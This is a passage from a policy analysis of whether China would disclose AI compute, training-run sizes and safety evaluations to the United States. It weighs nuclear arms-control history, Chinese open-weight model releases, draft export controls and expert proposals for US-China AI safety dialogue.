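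American history gives Chinese strategists some grounds to suspect that Washington would use talks on chips to preserve its lead. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) lists advantage over a rival as one of three reasons for negotiating, along with disarmament and stability, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. His main case is President Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Maurer, writing in an American journal, also defends the pursuit of advantage through arms control.

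Zhao made two other observations in 2020 that complicate the weaker-side argument. He said China had benefited from New START because the treaty made American forces more transparent and predictable, although Beijing was reluctant to admit it. China evidently sees the value of declarations when other countries make them. He also said China was determined to keep its advantage in land-based medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which the INF Treaty had banned for the United States and Russia. Since China did not want limits even on weapons in which it was ahead, it may still resist disclosure after it catches up in AI.

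He has since made a similar point about technology in general, telling The Economist for *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The magazine linked this to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, which it said had left officials wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place. It also reported that some people in China suspect that requests for AI safety data are a trick to obtain technical secrets. The suspicion has a practical basis because data used to monitor safety is hard to separate from data that helps to develop better models, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University pointed out in the same article.

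Zhao does not predict a flat refusal, however. In 2020 he thought that a vague invitation to join arms control talks frightened Beijing, but that concrete proposals on common interests could succeed, such as crisis management and the risk of escalation from new military technologies. He also called military transparency a promising area to explore. Six years later the Shenzhen declaration supported his view on talks about nuclear risk, but China had still not published a warhead number.

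A chapter in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) attributes China's resistance to transparency to its different assumptions about deterrence. These lead China to prefer broad declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States prefers numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about operations. The chapter adds that past progress did not come from China matching an American military capability. If that is right, waiting for the compute gap to close would not change much, but Beijing might be more willing to describe how it tests dangerous models than to disclose how much compute it has.

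### McGuire's forecast

McGuire extends the argument to AI. Before the May 2026 summit, he predicted that the Chinese government would view any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, and that it was extremely unlikely to accept one that stopped it from closing the gap with the United States. He supports this with the views of leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, whom he does not name. According to McGuire, they describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.

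The Chinese government's 2025 white paper on arms control gives McGuire some support by including military AI. But McGuire is forecasting how China would respond to limits, and disclosing its compute and capabilities would not limit them. A government could refuse to cap its training runs and still publish their size. This distinction matters less in light of the nuclear record, because China has withheld its warhead count even when nobody was asking it to cut anything.

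McGuire also attributes China's attitude to its leaders having no memory comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but that nine months later the two governments had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. His explanation may be right, but the agreements of 1963 are weak evidence that a scare makes governments transparent. Early that year, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. They did not settle the difference, and the treaty banned only tests that each side could check for from a distance. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

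China did agree with the United States in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. McGuire considers that a special case because he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The agreement also didn't require either government to disclose anything.

### Signing with the intention of cheating

A more hostile variant of this view holds that Beijing is eager to sign an AI treaty. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026) gives two reasons. It was written by Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the think tank that published it, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies. The first reason is that American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored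 it. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

They compare China with Germany, which broke the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and with the Soviet Union. They also accuse China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while preventing their enforcement. On AI, they cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty targets. A few months earlier, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The spying is good evidence that China will use AI against other countries, but it broke no treaty on AI. They cite no Chinese document or official for the claim that Beijing intends to cheat. They state in a footnote that Claude largely wrote the middle of the paper, where the spying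 case appears.

The nuclear record also poses a difficulty for Dodge and Hochberg. A government willing to make false declarations could have published a false warhead total at any time since 1964 without facing inspection, but China chose to say nothing. It also accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In partial defence of Dodge and Hochberg, American intelligence might have exposed a large lie, which would have embarrassed China more than silence. McGuire also calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments poor, though he gives no examples.

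Dodge and Hochberg's version of this view implies that Beijing would readily give figures for its chips and training runs and object only to having them checked, while McGuire's implies that it would be reluctant to give figures at all. Coe and Vaynman would reply to both that a cheat matters only if nobody can catch it. Dodge and Hochberg think nobody could, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without changing anything an inspector could count. That is a fair objection to monitoring how people use a model, but a much weaker one to monitoring chips. Their own remedy, which is to deny China chips and restrict even those already in circulation, would require Washington to know where the chips are.

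### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the evidence that bears on AI comes from named Chinese officials:

| Claim | Who makes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Openness exposes the weaker side | Fu Cong, Shen Dingli and a researcher at the foreign ministry's think tank | Nuclear and other military forces |
| Arms control serves the stronger party | Zhao, describing strategists he does not name | Arms control in general |
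| Great powers use arms control to protect their lead | McGuire, describing PLA strategists he does not name | Arms control in general |
| China used the 2024 talks in Geneva to press for relief from chip controls | McGuire, a former US official, and unnamed people who spoke to The Economist | AI |
| China would sign an AI treaty and break it | Dodge and Hochberg, citing no Chinese source | AI |

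None of these writers quotes a named Chinese official applying the weaker-side argument to AI. The two Chinese experts named in The Economist's article take a more cooperative line. Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told an audience in the US Capitol in April 2026 that they wanted global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow it down. Neither gave any numbers. Beijing has long spoken warmly about disarmament without disclosing numbers, so their remarks are weak evidence against the forecast.

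The American accounts have their own bias. McGuire helped to run the policy that Chinese diplomats complained about, and he wants tighter chip controls whatever Beijing says. But his recommendation, and that of Dodge and Hochberg, may be better evidence for Chinese resistance than anything they report about Chinese thinking. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the other side's temptation to exploit disclosure limits how much a state will disclose. McGuire wants Washington to cut off the American chips that China buys, rents and smuggles, and a list of China's chips would help it do so, a danger that officials in Beijing could see without having read any PLA strategist.

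### A mostly commercial technology

Companies own most of the chips and train most of the models, whereas governments own all the warheads. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests one way this should make disclosure easier. The trade-off between transparency and security is mild when the sites to inspect belong to civilian firms with no part in national security and outsiders already know a good deal about the country. It is severe when the military owns the sites and the government conceals much else. China is somewhere between the two. Private companies do much of the work, but the state is secretive, and inspectors at a data centre might come across military customers.

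Commercial use also makes cheating harder to detect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how governments can restrain the military uses of a technology without losing the civilian ones. Daley borrows its comparison of missile silos, which satellites can see and which are hard to mistake for anything else, with fermentation tanks, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers could see a ship that took years to build, but they could not agree to limit military aircraft because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

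A data centre resembles the shipyard from the outside, because it is large and uses so much power that others can find it. The work inside is more like that of the aircraft factory, since the same chips may serve shoppers one day and the army the next. This favours disclosing facts such as the number of chips at a site over disclosing what the chips are doing.

Military secrecy would apply to only part of this information, but companies have secrets too. A company that trained its models on smuggled Nvidia chips might lose its suppliers and its access to rented chips abroad if it declared them, so it would have reason to lobby against a chip list even if the army had no objection.

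## The view that AI disclosure will go differently

The main argument that AI disclosure will go differently from warhead transparency is that Chinese companies already publish much of what an American request would seek, though no treaty requires it. China keeps its warhead designs secret, but in 2026 several of its companies gave away working copies of their best models, and some explained in detail how they had built them.

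### Weights and technical reports

By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment that treats those models as a threat to US national security. The models have also grown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training and the usual measure of a model's size. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July, has 2.8 trillion. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it third on one ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's. In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights a week later, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

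The weights let outsiders test a model, but they do not reveal what text the company trained it on, how many chips it used, how many earlier attempts failed, or whether it has a better unreleased model.

Technical reports fill some of these gaps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the design of DeepSeek's latest model at length and reports that the Pro version was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time. A reader can estimate the size of the run from those two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to learn from it. That gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3. This figure leaves out the later stages of training and any experiments, but the report gives a much better basis for an estimate than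 American companies usually provide.

DeepSeek also published an estimate that V4's reasoning trailed the best American models by about three to six months. CAISI put V4's lag at eight months, so DeepSeek probably understated the gap. Even so, a Chinese company had volunteered the kind of measurement that Shen Dingli accused Washington of seeking from China's military.

DeepSeek has been less open about hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. The company's report on V3 put the final run at about 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American export rules of 2022, so DeepSeek could name the chip without admitting to a violation. Accounts of V4 conflict. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek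 trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, while Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed what hardware it used. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they had tested one of their techniques on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but that doesn't show which chips they used for the main run.

A company that had trained a leading model entirely on Huawei chips would have good reason to announce it, because the news would please Beijing and embarrass Washington. DeepSeek's silence about which chips it used is therefore weak evidence that at least some were Nvidia's, as Will DePue has alleged of its latest work. The choice of chips is also the subject that most interests the US Commerce Department. Whatever the reason for the silence, outsiders have learned more from voluntary publication about the size of Chinese training runs than about the chips used.

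### Statistics and filings

The Chinese government publishes one national figure for compute. Its National Data Administration put the country's total capacity at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, about a third of it for AI. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second.) The figure combines chips of every make and age, and a foreign reader cannot tell who owns them, where they are, or how many came from Nvidia. A state could publish such a figure to boast about its infrastructure without exposing its supply chain.

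*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents gathered in April 2024, from laws to company papers. It found strong agreement that users should be able to learn about the AI systems they deal with. One Chinese standard, TC260-003, requires developers to disclose some background information about their models, and companies must also register some algorithms with the government. The public can look up the names of registered services, but the regulator keeps the detailed filings.

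On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The Ministry of Commerce also required companies to register any export of these technologies in advance, starting that day and including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the list, and concluded that Beijing wanted better data before deciding what to license.

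*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's tests for a controlled model as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size of two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Officials cannot apply the first test unless companies tell them how large their runs are. If the rule takes effect in this form, the ministry will therefore hold the figures that a Chinese declaration of large training runs would need. By the rule of thumb above, V4-Pro's main run was only about a tenth of the threshold, so the ministry might have few runs to report at first. The rule would not make Beijing more willing to give Washington the figures, but Beijing could no longer claim not to know them.

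### Safety disclosure

Chinese companies have been much less forthcoming about dangerous abilities than about benchmark scores. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined AI companies from several countries in promising to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in late 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, issued a separate set of commitments for Chinese companies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) reissued them in July 2025 with slightly more on severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version.

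CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions and the nearest counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly because it wanted China to take part in international work on AI safety. CnAISDA would be a natural channel for exchanging test results between the two countries, but it has no evident power to make companies disclose anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that Beijing still lacked an evaluator with clear authority to assess the risks of advanced AI. The United States has a milder version of this problem, since CAISI has the expertise to test models but cannot control their release.

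The best Chinese example of safety disclosure comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each risk, the framework covers where people will use a model, who might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would help them. The laboratory also published results from its own tests, which drew on international practice. These publications show that an institution close to the Chinese state can release this kind of information without trouble, but the companies that make China's leading models have not disclosed as much.

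CAICT, a state body, tested the security of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of its reported results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An American official who received such a report would learn that a Chinese model was dangerous, but not which one. CAICT's researchers have also observed that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to severe risks and malicious intentions, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. If the two governments exchanged safety evaluations, the documents could therefore cover different subjects.

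Concordia AI does name companies. Its monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, and measures the risk that their models would help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or would escape human control. Its staff wrote in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that developers' self-assessments lacked common standards and independent checks. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* (August 2026) that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The Chinese authorities have so far tolerated a Beijing organisation publishing assessments in English of how dangerous Chinese models are.

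The companies' own documents contain less information. The Economist reported in May 2026 that the documents accompanying DeepSeek V4 omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. The table of contents of DeepSeek's technical report has headings for Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none for safety. The Economist suggested that Chinese laboratories might think their models too weak to pose the most serious dangers, or might lack the time and money to test them. Several Chinese people who spoke with the Asia Society at the World AI Conference in Shanghai gave a similar explanation, saying that American chip restrictions left companies with less compute for testing (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). This explanation suits them, but it may also be true.

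If these explanations are right, some Chinese companies have no results to withhold. DeepSeek might not answer an American request for its findings on biological weapons because it had not run the tests, and Washington could easily mistake the silence for concealment. Beijing would have to order more testing before it could disclose much. That would be a larger concession than publishing existing results, although it would also make China safer.

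### Why companies show what they can do

Training a leading open model in 2026 costs about $200 million, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), so companies that give their models away must expect a return. One return is reach. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, reported that developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which was over four times the total for Google's and Meta's open models together. Downloads exaggerate use, because software often fetches the same model repeatedly, but the lead is too large for that to explain all of it. Another return is prestige, which matters most to small companies that were little known abroad. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, points out that neither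 return pays for the training.

A shortage of chips can even be a reason to publish. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company still planned to release the weights within the week, which would help serve that demand by letting other organisations run the model on their own machines. According to the weaker-side argument, a company short of compute will hide its position, but Moonshot's shortage became public because too many people wanted its product.

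The government benefits too. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* observes that DeepSeek's success showed that China was closer behind the United States than most people had thought, probably including many Chinese officials. Chatham House argues that cheap, open and capable models support China's diplomacy and its effort to write international rules for AI. Twenty-nine countries signed on as founders when Beijing launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. A missile can deter without being proven, but countries that want help with AI will look for models that work, which gives China a strong reason to let them see its own.

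The comparison with missiles also counts against the optimists. China paraded its missiles but kept the number of its warheads secret. Its companies display their AI models to attract users, but they have become vaguer about their chips, since details could draw the attention of the US Commerce Department. In both fields, Chinese organisations have shown their capabilities but said little about quantities. If that pattern holds, evaluation results should be the easiest AI disclosure for Beijing and chip holdings the hardest, with training runs in between.

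Another objection to treating all this publication as a precedent is that companies publish for their own reasons and can stop when those reasons change. The government does not vouch for their reports, and a company breaks no promise by publishing less the next time. Chinese officials would decide how to answer a request from Washington, and they would ask what the United States meant to do with the information. Beijing's practice on missile launches fits this objection well, since it gives warnings but refuses to be obliged to give them.

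The optimists have a partial reply. Once a company has published the size of its model and the amount of text it trained on, the state reveals almost nothing by repeating those numbers in a formal declaration, so the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe mostly disappears. The state's reluctance to accept an obligation is still a real obstacle, but a smaller one than the fear of exposing weaknesses. This reply covers only information that companies have published, and it holds only as long as they keep publishing.

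### Have Chinese companies become more closed in 2026?

Chinese AI companies seemed to be moving toward closed models in the spring. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that Alibaba was offering two new Qwen models only through its own cloud and that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model. The Chinese companies needed the revenue from paying customers because American ones had raised many times more from investors. ASPI's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cited technicians at Moonshot who said its research team favoured open releases while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed ones.

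Over the summer, Chinese companies moved back toward open weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3, and Alibaba and MiniMax promised to release the weights of their new flagship models. Since Alibaba had led the retreat from open weights in April, its promise for Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest sign that commercial pressure had not ended open releases of China's most advanced models. Most large companies now appear to keep some models closed and open others, and their choice can change from one release to the next.

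The state became more restrictive over the same months. CNAS (2026), citing a Reuters report, says the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release. The ministry justified the October draft by the danger that criminals or other hostile groups would use Chinese models to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It did not publicly argue that openness exposed China to a stronger rival.

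The draft is milder than it first looks. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simplified procedures, including automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. Z.ai had begun a staged release of GLM-5.3 by September, and the weights were downloadable by 22 October, days after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Concordia AI wrote that the controls did not mean the end of open weights. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts a tiered system, which would presumably control the most dangerous models more tightly than others.

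On balance, companies were about as open in the autumn as at the start of the year, but their openness depended more on official permission. The two-trillion-parameter limit already covers models the size of Kimi K3 if their developers trained them on data the state considers important. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Beijing could therefore stop the publication of China's best models by refusing licences, without a new law.

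Keeping its best model weights secret would not necessarily make China less willing to tell Washington about its models. American companies do the same and still publish long accounts of how they tested theirs. But foreign agencies could no longer test China's best models without asking. Washington would then have to rely on Chinese evaluation results and would have more reason to offer something in return.

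### Xiao Qian's proposal

On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, published a proposal for exchanges between the two governments. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises her argument. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap and both clearly face the risk. She proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises simulating AI emergencies, talks on terminology and risk classification, and a means of communicating about AI incidents. She was particularly worried about hackers and terrorists, and about malfunctions that the other side might mistake for a deliberate attack.

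Her proposal is the clearest Chinese case for treating some AI disclosure as a shared interest, though it is a scholar's proposal, not government policy. It leaves open whether the two sides would exchange test methods or test results. Methods are much easier to share, because a laboratory can explain how it checks whether a model would help someone make a pathogen without revealing how its own models performed. The Economist described a similar arrangement, in which both countries would adopt common tests but each would keep its results private. That would improve safety if both sides ran the tests honestly, but neither would learn anything about the other's models.

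Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has gone a little further. In March 2026, at the first meeting of an expert group he chairs, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Governments could hardly do this without seeing the results. The group's vice-chairs include people from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so his audience extended beyond academics.

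Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that other Chinese experts worry joint evaluations could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. Its author expects Beijing to treat "white-box" inspection, in which the tester sees a model's weights, code and training data, as crossing a red line. Anyone can already download the weights of open models, but the objection still applies to their code and training data, and to every model that a company or the army has not released.

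Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing two days after Xiao, was willing to exchange evaluation methods and safety incident reports, but only if both sides did so. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment systems that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Washington already restricts Chinese access to cloud services, so for Cai a discussion of testing leads quickly to export controls.

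## The view that the terms offered will decide

China opened its weapons laboratories to American visitors in the 1980s and 1990s and stopped after the Cox Report. Some observers infer that its openness about AI will also depend on circumstances, mainly what Washington gives in return, whether American companies open up too, and how far ahead the United States is when it asks. They disagree most about whether a wider American lead would push Beijing towards an agreement or make it more secretive.

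### Openness in exchange for chips

The most obvious thing Washington could offer is chips. Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider loosening export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and argued that Americans should be open to compromising on them because they had not kept China from building powerful AI. China would have to reveal something about its chips or models for Washington to know whether China was keeping such a pact.

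China has traded promises for American technology before. In 1991 the United States restricted sales of satellites and fast computers to China because Chinese companies had supplied missile technology to Pakistan. Beijing promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and Washington lifted the sanctions in 1992. Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993 after concluding that the transfers had continued, and lifted them in 1994 after Beijing renewed its promise. These deals show that Beijing will bargain over American technology, but it offered promises about its behaviour and disclosed no figures.

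A more recent offer, of H200 chips, went badly even though Washington asked for no information about Chinese AI. Beijing disliked the terms, which included testing the chips in the United States. Handing over a list of data centres and the chips inside them would be a much larger concession than accepting those tests.

It is also unclear whether Beijing wants this trade. American accounts of the 2024 talks describe Chinese diplomats complaining about chip controls, but this does not show that China would disclose anything in exchange for lifting them. Concordia AI summarised four Chinese expert commentaries from the week of the May 2026 summit, and according to its summary, none made chip relief a condition for talks on safety. In one of the four, *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University (2026) assumed that the United States was "unlikely to loosen its grip on key technology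 chains" and proposed cooperation anyway. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily on 12 November 2026 accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports, but did not suggest what China might disclose if the controls were lifted.

Beijing can also offer concessions other than openness in exchange for relief from chip restrictions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire in late November 2026. Beijing could extend the suspension, or promise not to restrict rare earths again, without revealing anything about its data centres, so Washington would get openness only if it insisted on it.

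Even if both governments wanted the trade, they would have trouble timing it. Chinese negotiators would want the chips first, because China could not take back a list once it had handed it over. The Americans would want the list first, because they could revoke a licence but could not easily recover chips already delivered. The two sides could go site by site, with Washington licensing chips for a particular data centre after China declared what was already in it. That would suit ordinary commercial sites, but China would have little reason to put forward any that held smuggled chips or served the army.

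### Who discloses first

Cai's essay gives the fullest Chinese account of what reciprocity would require. She proposes that the two countries exchange testing methods and agree on common terms for risks and compatible formats for evaluations. She would not accept one country's own test results as equivalent to an international standard. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek are such results, so Beijing might refuse to discuss them even if they were accurate. She also rules out using safety evaluation as a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". She does not mention the number of chips or the size of training runs, although "core engineering parameters" is vague enough to cover a description of the hardware.

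Treasury Secretary Bessent used similar language on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent and Cai were therefore describing much the same exchange of methods. It would require each side to give up little, so the terms would matter only once one government asked the other for numbers.

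Cai wants both sides to move together. Another Chinese scholar, Liu Chong, has called for American companies to disclose first. This is closer to Beijing's position on nuclear weapons, which is that the largest arsenals must shrink first. Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, attributes this position partly to China's early experience. In 1964 the Chinese government described the 1963 test ban between Washington, London and Moscow as a "big fraud" meant to preserve their nuclear monopoly. Rust also thinks an American demand for three-way limits is unreasonable because China's arsenal is much smaller. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, while China had deployed 24 by his count. In his view China is willing to engage but refuses "one-sided terms".

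China's willingness to follow if the stronger side disclosed first has been tested once. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan said that the countries with the largest arsenals had a duty to disclose first. The United States published its warhead total in 2010, but China did not respond with its own. Beijing could reply that Russia had not published a total and that the American arsenal was still many times larger than China's. But the episode suggests that American openness alone would not lead China to publish a warhead count, and it is a reason to doubt that China would list its chips if Liu's condition were met.

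For AI, how much Liu is asking depends on what is disclosed. American companies have largely gone first on evaluation results. They already publish long accounts of how they test models for dangerous abilities, and Chinese companies have published much less. But outsiders can estimate the size of most leading Chinese training runs and few of the recent American ones, and an American government that wanted Chinese figures would first have to get American figures from its own companies. American companies also own far more chips than Chinese ones do. Declaring those chips would show Beijing how large the American advantage is, but it would not help China reduce it.

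### Would a wider American lead make Beijing more willing?

Before the May summit, McGuire argued that China would not accept an effective agreement while it believed it could catch up and did not fear American punishment for cheating. He saw three options for Washington. It could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaved well. It could wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could close every loophole in its controls until its lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire recommended the third because he expected Chinese leaders who were falling further behind to see American AI as a grave threat to their security. He thought they would then value an agreement that placed even modest limits on American AI, and would comply with it because superior American models would detect cheating.

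McGuire explained the modest results of the September summit in the same way. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he told a panel they might be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China was near enough to believe it could catch up. Bessent also credits the US lead with bringing China into talks. Domino Theory reported that he told CNBC in May he doubted the talks would be the same if China held such a lead.

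The American AI company Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. It argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would spend less time on safety before each release, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain from the controls. Its argument also concerns how carefully companies build AI, and a government could regulate them carefully and still disclose nothing to its rival.

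Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, objected that the memo did not explain how deeper safety talks could survive the diplomatic damage. He argued that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes makes technical dialogue harder. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law has made a similar complaint. East View Press' *AI for Good* reports her view that the abuse of the concept of security for geopolitical reasons has badly damaged trust in technology cooperation. She said confrontation in cyberspace and competition over critical information infrastructure had made it harder to cooperate on subjects such as risk assessment.

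Events since 2022 do not clearly support either side. Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and high-bandwidth memory in 2024, yet China agreed to talks in 2024 and again in 2026, so Triolo's warning is too strong if he means that controls prevent dialogue. If he means that they prevent disclosure, the claim is untested, because neither government has yet offered to disclose much. McGuire's theory depends on a wider American lead, which his policy has not so far achieved. After more than three years of controls, CAISI still estimated that China lagged by about eight months. McGuire blames the loopholes. He may be right, but closing them all would also require the cooperation of countries that sell and host the chips.

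McGuire's theory also has a gap on disclosure, because he predicts that a frightened China would accept limits, which is a different concession from openness. If American AI threatened Chinese security as gravely as he expects, the weaker-side argument would be stronger, and Beijing would have more reason to hide which data centres mattered most. It might accept a cap on the size of its training runs and still reject the inspections that would show whether it was complying.

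### What Moscow did when it was behind

Another school holds that rivals open up only when neither is far ahead. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. The Soviet Union is the best case to examine, because Washington asked it for much the same thing for forty years while the balance between them changed:

| Year | Balance between the two | What Washington proposed | What Moscow did |
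|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Only the United States had the bomb | An international authority to control nuclear materials and inspect every country | Refused, and asked for a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first |
| 1955 | The United States had far more bombs and long-range bombers | An exchange of plans of military sites, with photographic flights | Refused |
| 1963 | The United States had several times as many warheads | Seven inspections a year to check a test ban | Offered three |
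| 1972 | The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, the United States more warheads | A treaty limiting missile launchers | Negotiated largely from American figures for Soviet forces |
| 1979 | Rough parity | A treaty with an agreed set of force data | Declared 2,504 launchers and bombers |
| 1987 | The Soviet Union had more of the missiles concerned | Inspections to check a ban on them | Accepted |

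The early cases count against McGuire. The American lead was never larger than in 1946, yet Moscow neither accepted inspection nor stopped work on its own bomb. It also insisted that the country that was ahead disarm first, as China later did. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed at Geneva that the two countries exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them, a proposal called Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range bombers, so the flights would have exposed Soviet weakness. A year later the United States began sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union and soon discovered how few bombers there were.

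McGuire could answer that the Soviet Union in 1955 expected to catch up, as China does now, and so was never in the position he wants for Beijing. That is true, but it makes his condition very hard to meet. If the Soviet Union still believed it could catch up in 1946, when it had no bomb, China, which trails by eight months, might not lose hope at 18 or 24 months.

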